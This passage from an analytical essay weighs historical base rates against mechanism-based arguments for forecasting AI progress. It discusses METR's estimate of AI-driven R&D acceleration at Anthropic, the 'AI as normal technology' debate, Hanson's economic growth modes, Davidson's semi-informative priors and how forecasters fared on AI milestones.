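| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
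| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

For most of the history of chips, engineers still decided what to build and companies had to build it. Those steps limited the speed of the whole process. Runaway improvement requires AI to speed up nearly every step, and no earlier tool has come close to doing that.

The same formula supports Thorstad, who warns that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an explosion. Companies would have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and they are unlikely to make all of that thousands of times as efficient overnight. If even a tenth of the process keeps its old speed, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is a serious obstacle to unlimited growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still far exceed anything bridge builders have experienced.

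### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and studied internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

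The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to estimate AI's own contribution. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the pace of progress due to AI at 1.7 times its historical level. A simple calculation gives the same result, since 80 per cent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If we apply the same share to METR's whole range, AI's contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

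Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If *λ* is 0.6, raising the pace by a factor of 1.7 takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent, and they sharply shortened their forecasts as a result. Others were surprised too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

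Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. According to The Indian Express, those using its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months before. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. If research effort had grown twelvefold and *λ* were 0.6, progress would be 4.4 times as fast, above METR's whole range. Either the employees were overestimating, or most of their extra productivity was limited by a bottleneck.

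METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae adds that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research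 group says*.

Even so, AI is probably contributing substantially to its own improvement, which no bridge has done. That confirms the third step of the argument from mechanism. It is less clear whether it also counts against the feedback claim. In the model, if computing power and human staff stayed constant, progress could speed up only if *λ* were larger than *β*. But computing power was growing, and a company that runs more AI assistants can speed up its research for a while even if *λ* is smaller than *β*. People also still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them.

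Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the returns at every later level of ability. METR had little confidence even in its finding that there would be no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, according to Infobae. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, and also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

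### An exemption that can never lose

*But AI is Different*, an essay that a blogger posted for an unnamed friend, criticizes the habit of exempting AI from historical comparisons. When someone points out that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, defenders of the exemption reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If someone says that computing power limits progress, they reply that a more intelligent system would find a way around the limit. The essay calls the premise that AI is different "self-sealing", since no fact about present systems could prove its defenders wrong. They can place superintelligence outside any sample of past cases, assume that enough intelligence overcomes every obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it always differs in the way they need.

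The essay also argues that such reasoning has a poor record. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable.

These are fair complaints about anyone who answers every objection by saying that a superintelligence would think of something. They apply less well to the argument from mechanism, because *λ* could turn out to be smaller than *β*, or AI could turn out to be useless at research. The essay itself says that current systems show no recursive self-improvement. METR's findings now count against that claim, at least if the term includes AI that helps people to improve AI. If METR had found no speed-up, that would have supported the essay's claim.

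A commenter going by Luci, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, replied that the essay's point about prediction applies to both sides. Luci argued that if nobody can confidently say AI is different, nobody can confidently say it is relevantly the same either, and that including an unprecedented system in a class is no better justified than excluding it. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious, because the stakes are lopsided.

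The first half of this reply is right, and it applies to the slogan about enormous bridges. But it doesn't follow that both positions will always be equally unsupported, because people can test claims about mechanism. Arguing from uncertainty to caution also requires a separate argument about the downsides of caution. Another commenter made the useful point that the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it can take over all mental work, because AI has a much clearer way of doing that than electricity or television had.

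### What would count against the exemption

People who treat AI as an exception because it can do research should say in advance what would change their minds. Several possible findings would count against them:

- AI takes over more and more of the research at leading companies, but the pace of improvement stays at about twice the old rate or falls back.
- Researchers repeat METR's measurement across many developers, using tasks that are hard to check, and find little or no speed-up.
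- A company greatly increases the number of AI researchers it runs while keeping the computing power for experiments fixed, and progress hardly changes.
- Each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much research effort as the one before, which would mean that *β* is larger than *λ*.
- Generation times stop falling because training and testing a new system can't go any faster. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report these times.
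- Progress continues to depend on how many people are choosing the research questions, however much AI does of the rest.

The fifth finding would rule out growth towards infinity but would still allow a dangerous speed-up. The first would be stronger evidence, provided computing power hadn't slowed down at the same time. One bad year for AI research wouldn't be enough, since returns can fall and then recover. But if AI did nearly all the research for several years and progress still didn't accelerate, its ability to do research would no longer be a good reason to treat it differently from bridges.

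## Comparing AI with electricity, industry and farming

A new bridge changes how people cross one river, so many people who find bridges a poor comparison for AI prefer to compare it with electricity. Electricity spread through most of the economy and changed how people did almost every kind of work, which is why economists call it a general-purpose technology. Steam power was another. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which only makes bakers more productive.

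Electricity, industry and farming had enormous effects, but these came slowly. This suggests that AI might improve quickly and still take decades to change the economy, a forecast the argument from bridges doesn't include.

### Fifty years to rearrange a factory

Inventors had working electric motors in the late 1800s, but motors didn't transform factories until about fifty years later, according to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*. In the old factories, one engine turned a central shaft, and the machines stood in a line along it. An owner could replace the engine with one large electric motor and leave everything else as it was, but the big gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which required new equipment and a new factory layout.

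A new technology can even increase the use of an old one at first. An agricultural census of 1860 reported the surprising finding that railways tended to raise the number and value of horses.

The fifty-year delay is only one case, though. Kishtainy notes that computing paid off faster than steam, so the delays may be getting shorter. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that electrification helped his profession predict the late payoff from computers, but he gives equal weight to the fact that the productivity boom from information technology then faded early.

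How long the gains last also depends on the kind of technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. If a tool like the light bulb raises output per hour by 10 per cent as it spreads over ten years, growth is about one percentage point higher each year for that decade, then falls back to its old rate, although output stays 10 per cent higher. A dynamo keeps prompting further inventions, and a microscope improves research itself. If AI is like a microscope, its effect on growth could last much longer, but microscopes have never led to runaway growth.

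### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. The last column of the table below applies the same stages to factories.

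| Stage | Example from AI | Counterpart in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | The electric motor |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Machines with their own motors |
| Early adoption | People who use AI to create simple apps | The first owners to install such machines |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | New layouts for whole factories |

Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

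Slow adoption can also slow invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human in history after about three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for some 20 years. Waymo has to test each improvement on real roads. When developers can find a system's flaws only by watching people use it, the pace of use limits how fast they can improve it.

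This is the part of the theory that bears on the pace and feedback claims, and it applies only where learning requires the outside world. The main thesis supports none of the three claims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and they told readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that their disappointment was no reason to agree with them. Someone who cites their work as evidence that AI will soon stop improving has misread it.

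They do predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at two tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections, for instance, involve a lot of chance, and they think teams of skilled forecasters with simple software already get close to the best possible result.

### The case that AI is abnormal

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that some forecasting error is unavoidable but that it sees no reason why people should already have reached the limit. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 would have named professional pundits, and in 2010 a few unusually talented individuals, whom teams have since beaten. This is a good reason not to assume that today's best human forecasters are as good as forecasting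 can get. It doesn't show how much improvement is still possible, and the group concedes that there may not be much.

The larger dispute is over adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as predicting who is likely to commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old techniques. They also cited a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replied that these examples show how the most cautious institutions behave, while the most aggressive users determine the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT immediately without asking anyone.

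The two sides disagree about how many doctors use AI for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which most doctors used AI, but the tasks included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

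Counts of users can hide how little people use a thing. Narayanan's slides report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The effect on the economy is roughly

gain in productivity = share of hours that use AI × gain in each of those hours

The study behind these figures estimated that AI raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that it made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40 per cent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is true of a few decisions, but most of the economy is work that takes hours.

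Its best argument is about who adopts AI rather than how many people do. In its scenario, the most important users are AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone, so slow adoption by hospitals and courts wouldn't delay the use of AI to improve AI. An intelligence explosion could be well under way before most offices had reorganised. The history of factories can't rule this out, because electric motors didn't design better motors.

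Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides would only talk past each other. They did explain why self-improvement plays such a small part in their theory. They think powerful AI is limited mostly by things outside the system, such as access to real-world data and institutions' willingness to change, and that better technical design can't remove these limits. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

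A later reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. An unprecedented technology could also have gradual effects at first, so the early years can't show which kind AI is. This is correct, and it applies equally to the argument that the rapid spread of chatbots proves AI is unprecedented.

### What both sides expected, and 2026

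In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, the result won't be normal at all.

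The agreement implies that the right reference class for AI depends on whether AI becomes able to do its users' jobs. Electricity may be the right comparison for AI today but the wrong one in ten years. We can't use electricity's history to predict when, or whether, that change will come, because electricity never went through it.

The joint statement also said that AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on those puzzles in November 2026 suggest that this was right. The statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's results on matrix multiplication came more than two years earlier. Although people chose the problem, the result is plainly a discovery, so even the side known for predicting fast progress was too cautious here.

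The evidence on useful work is more mixed. AI agents improved very quickly on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but they still fail most of them. AI companies have adopted AI very quickly, as the AI Futures Project predicted, but METR measured a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic than employees reported. Exaggeration may explain part of that gap, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect some gap even in the organisations where adoption is easiest.

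### Three growth rates in two million years

Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, while electricity changed most kinds of work without obviously causing a similar jump in growth. Robin Hanson used farming and industry as a reference class in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that output grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for a very long time, then switched to a much faster one. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and, in his fitted curve, every 6.3 years under industry.

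To extrapolate, divide each doubling time by the next. Growth became 224,000 / 909, or about 246, times as fast with farming, and 909 / 6.3, or about 144, times as fast with industry. If a new mode brings a speed-up of similar size, then

next doubling time = present doubling time / speed-up

which gives between 9 and 16 days. The answer depends heavily on the figure for industry. World output has recently grown by only about 3 or 4 per cent a year, which means a doubling time of around 20 years, so it is worth trying slower rates too.

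| Doubling time under industry | Speed-up from farming to industry | Next doubling time, if that speed-up repeats | Next doubling time, if the speed-up from hunting to farming repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 144 | 16 days | 9 days |
| 15 years | 61 | 3 months | 22 days |
| 20 years | 45 | 5 months | 30 days |

An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. So an outside view can predict more drastic change than most people who expect an intelligence explosion would predict in writing. Anyone who cites history to dismiss explosive growth has to explain why they use the history of bridges rather than the history of economic growth.

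Hanson also estimated when the next mode would begin. Each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one took over. Assuming industry became dominant around 1900, the next mode would take over in about 2020 if output doubles every 15 years, or in about 2060 if it doubles every 20. Hanson wrote that the data only "weakly" suggested a new mode within a century.

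These forecasts are weak partly because three growth modes contain only two transitions, and a forecaster who has seen two speed-ups knows very little about the size of a third. Even the number of modes is uncertain, because Hanson found that a sum of four exponentials fitted the data about as well as his combination of three. If the change from farming to industry was really two equal steps, each made growth about 12 times as fast, and the next doubling time would be about six months instead of 16 days.

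The early figures are partly guesswork too. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so researchers infer it from population estimates. To reach 200 million people by AD 1, the population would have had to double about every 940 years if it was 5 million in 5000 BC, or about every 1,500 years if it was 20 million.

A more serious problem is that the pattern comes without a mechanism. To double output in a month, people or machines would have to build as many factories, power stations and houses in that month as now exist, and the extrapolation doesn't explain how they could. Hanson suggested the cause could be machines that can replace human workers, since the supply of labour could then grow as fast as factories could build the machines. This is reasonable, but it comes from thinking about how machines work, and the growth record is no more evidence for it than for any other cause.

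### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think that disagreements like these explain most of the argument over whether AI will transform society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that what separates them is mainly their view of how technology changes over long periods, not their technical knowledge of AI. They identify three questions that everyone has to answer, at least implicitly:

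- Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back?

For the last question, they describe three possible outcomes. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If both multiply at the same rate, progress stays steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates.

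Forecasts based on growth curves have been wrong in both directions. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams generalised the growth in coal extraction into a law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. The earlier data did not reveal the mistake in either case.

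Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists have more to prove, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. Fisher and Severini add that belief in transformative AI can help bring it about, because companies and states will race to build it first if they expect it to arrive.

They go too far in treating the questions as beyond scientific proof. Whether innovations outrun bottlenecks is close to the question of whether *λ* exceeds *β* in the model of AI research, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that researchers can measure at least part of it. Sceptics also have to justify their view, since a confident prediction of steady progress requires innovations and bottlenecks to stay in balance for decades, and nobody has explained why they should.

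### Tests for continuity or rupture

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's risks with those of nuclear technology, its effect on work with that of the Industrial Revolution, and its place in the history of computing with that of the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. It proposes using observation to settle whether AI is following the pattern of past technologies or breaking with it, and gives five tests for doing so. The last column of the table below applies these tests to the evidence from 2026.

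| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of rupture | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models predict performance | They fail abruptly in many areas | Mixed: growth stayed smooth but was faster than most forecasters expected |
| Self-improvement | People direct the research | AI materially improves itself without human oversight | Continuity, though AI now does much of the work |
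| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Unclear: METR's audits depend on what companies let it publish |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit progress | The limits disappear | Continuity |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | Continuity so far |

Tests like these are more useful than another analogy because people on both sides can agree on them in advance. But they are better at detecting a sudden break than a rapid acceleration. The AI Futures Project says its own forecast contains no discontinuities, only very fast growth, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, continuous but not safe to ski down. An intelligence explosion that followed a smooth curve could pass the forecastability test until the end. The self-improvement test has a similar weakness,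 because people might keep formal control of research that was moving ten times as fast as they could follow.

Makrehchi also argues from history that true singularities don't happen. He lists seven great upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and observes that societies eventually absorbed all of them. With no singularities in seven cases, the formula that Freitas-Groff used gives a starting estimate of 6.25 per cent for the chance of one, which is not negligible for an event this large. An upheaval that societies absorb can also do great harm. The list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of plants, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Societies carried on after both, but tens of millions of people died.

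### From artefacts to eras

Economic eras show that the speed of progress can change everywhere at once, which people trying to predict AI can't learn from bridges or any list of artefacts. A farmer in 1700 could have cited thousands of years of slow growth as evidence that it would continue, and would have been wrong within a few generations.

This comparison has far fewer cases, with worse records, and it measures world output rather than technical capability. World output depends on how many people there are, how much they have built and how widely they use what they know. Even perfect figures would be a poor guide to the ceiling claim, because AI could become far more capable than people while output barely moved, or level off early and still raise output for decades as it spread.

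The class of eras is also biased, since farming and industry are in it only because growth sped up after they arrived. A fairer class would contain every technology that might have started a new era, including those that didn't, such as printing, electricity and computing. If historians counted 24 general-purpose technologies, and two of them had led to a new growth mode, the base rate would be 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. That is much higher than anyone would get from bridges, and much lower than Hanson's extrapolation might suggest. It also leaves out the feature of AI that people argue about most, the ability to do research, which none of the 24 had.

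## How forecasts of AI from base rates have turned out

Some people have used base rates to forecast AI. Many forecasters predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, such as a test score or a medal, and several of those dates have passed, so the predictions can be checked. People who expected slow progress made poor forecasts about AI in the 2020s, but it is much harder to establish whether base rates misled them.

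### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made one of the most careful attempts to forecast advanced AI from an outside view. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into it and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

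In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts by giving the first year a chance of 1/*k*, as if *k* earlier trials had produced one success. Each real year of failure adds a trial without adding a success, so after *n* failures

chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + *k*)

To get the chance over several years, multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

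chance of success within *m* years = *m* / (*n* + *k* + *m* − 1)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace sets *k* at 2, which gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20 per cent, of AGI in those 16 years. But it also implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and 91 per cent within ten. Davidson considered this absurd for such an ambitious project, so he used classes of past cases to choose a larger *k*. The last two columns below apply the formula with research starting in 1956 and in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable.

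| Basis for *k* | *k* | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 2 | 20% | 43% |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists are trying to build, optimistic reading | 50 | 12% | 19% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | 130 | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 170 | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
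| Ambitious technologies, lowest reading | 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For transformative technologies, Davidson treated 1/130 as an upper limit on the first year's chance. He thought ambitious technologies were the most relevant class, but *k* ranged from 50 to 3,000 depending on how that class was interpreted.

The starting date matters much less when *k* is large, since someone who expected centuries of work learns little from a few decades of failure. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2 per cent when *k* is 300. But a year of ancient history contained far less technical progress than a recent one. Weighting each year by its progress makes the years from 5000 BC to 1956 together count as only 139 trials, which raises the chance to 3.1 per cent.

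Davidson's central value for *k* was 300. His central estimate rose from 4 to 15 per cent when he counted growth in computing power, rather than years, as trials, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. After combining several versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

Nobody can score that forecast until 2036, but we can see how the simple formula's estimates change with new evidence. With *k* at 300, five more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. They also lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent, because less time remains. The formula counts each of the five years from 2021 to 2025 as a failure, even though AI systems became able to write software and solve competition mathematics in that time.

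Davidson said that his framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are, and he offered its result as a starting point for people to update. An 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 is odds of 2 to 23. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't would raise the odds to 20 to 23, or about 47 per cent. So a forecaster could start from a low base rate and still expect AGI fairly soon after looking at evidence about AI itself.

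### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that allows a more direct test, because some of its questions now have answers. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast shorter-run questions accurately in earlier contests, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they worked through four stages over several months, refining their forecasts in teams and competing for prizes for good written reasoning. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

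The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Four of them were about what AI would be able to do. Three of these concerned the tests MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

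| Milestone | Probability superforecasters gave to the outcome | Probability AI experts gave to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had corrected much of the error, while superforecasters kept guessing too low.

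Cautious forecasts were more accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts in that field expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields.

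The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts did about as well as the trend rule, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. These comparisons pool every subject, including rare events that didn't happen, so they can't show how much better the trend rule would have done on AI. Still, the no-change rule fails on a benchmark where scores are climbing fast.

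### What the forecasters wrote

The superforecasters' written reasoning only partly supports the explanation that they looked up how rarely technologies make dramatic progress and trusted that figure too much. Hadshar's summary of that reasoning is indirect evidence about their errors on the four scored milestones, because it covers questions about AGI, computing power and AI risk instead.

Some teams argued from past cases, noting that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for around 75 years and citing Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions in particular. Their argument resembles the class of failed prophecies from the 2010 dispute on LessWrong. One team said its members differed mainly over whether to project from very recent trends or longer-term ones.

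Many of the arguments for slow progress were about how AI works rather than about base rates. Forecasters thought scaling laws might stop holding, training data might run out, or skill at one task might not carry over to others. Some expected the last few per cent of the problem to take most of the work, citing driverless cars, an analogy based on one case. Base rates contributed to the forecasters' caution, but we can't say how much. Someone who ignored base rates could have underestimated progress for any of the other reasons.

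Some of the forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070. They gave 3 per cent for the same event by 2100, although that allows thirty more years for it to happen. Experts gave 16 per cent by 2070 and 10 per cent by 2100. Consistent use of a base rate, or of any other method, would not produce a lower probability for the longer period.

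The Olympiad question, on which both groups look worst, also involved luck. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. If the organisers had replaced one of the five with another problem as hard as the sixth, both systems would have missed gold, and the forecast of 2.3 per cent would look much more sensible. OpenAI's result also came from a team of only three people, who took on the project a few months before the contest, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

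People who preferred trends or mechanisms to base rates didn't expect the medal either. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which predates the tournament, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent, seven times the superforecasters' figure. Christiano, who took the other side, gave 4 per cent to a version of the question about solving the contest's hardest problem.

### Forecasts built from parts

Two other well-known forecasts were based on estimates of what advanced AI would require. People often cite them in the same debate, but neither relied mainly on the record of past technologies, so neither shows much about forecasting from base rates.

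In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They gave 60 per cent to finding the right algorithms, 40 per cent to AI learning faster than people, 16 per cent to running costs falling far enough, 60 per cent to cheap and capable robots, and 46 per cent to a huge expansion in chips and power. The other five estimates were the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. The product of all ten was 0.4 per cent.

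This method is valid if the estimates are conditional, but the result is extremely sensitive to them. A product of 0.4 per cent over ten steps means a typical step of about 58 per cent. If the typical step were 80 per cent, the result would be 11 per cent, and at 90 per cent it would be 35 per cent. The same events can also make several steps more likely. Rapid progress in algorithms, for example, would lower running costs and give investors a reason to build more chip factories and power stations. Someone who estimates each step separately will tend to miss this. The forecast also requires robots, which makes its target harder to reach than AGI in Davidson's sense. It can't be scored yet because 2043 is far away.

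Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. It then estimated when someone could afford that much. Hadshar reports that the model gave a 46 per cent chance that enough computing power would be attainable by 2050. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

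Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, which now looks far too cautious. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) later estimated that the requirement had been halving about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement to a quarter, while halving every eight months cuts it to less than a hundredth. Defenders of the outside view warn about this kind of error in detailed models of AI, but this one made the forecast too slow rather than too fast.

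Hadshar also reports that when researchers replaced several of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' own estimates, the chance of enough computing power by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 per cent, and the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2080. The chance by 2070 was about 35 per cent, nine times the 3.8 per cent that superforecasters gave when asked directly about transformative AI. The two figures use different definitions of transformative AI, and the superforecasters may not have believed Cotra's model. But their views on the price of computing and how much companies would spend clearly leave much of their scepticism unexplained.

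### Forecasts that came too soon

For most of the history of AI, the embarrassing forecasts were too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That same year Good, whose paper introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Two decades later the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

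Anyone who distrusted all optimistic predictions about AI because earlier ones had failed would have been right for decades. But we can't use the collection to estimate how often optimists are wrong, because it lists only predictions that have failed or are still open.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts hits as well as misses. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

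The size of a forecast's error also matters, since it can be a few months or several decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. He thought readers would have done well to assume that anything these people promised in six months would take six to 18. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts fell between them and the company heads.

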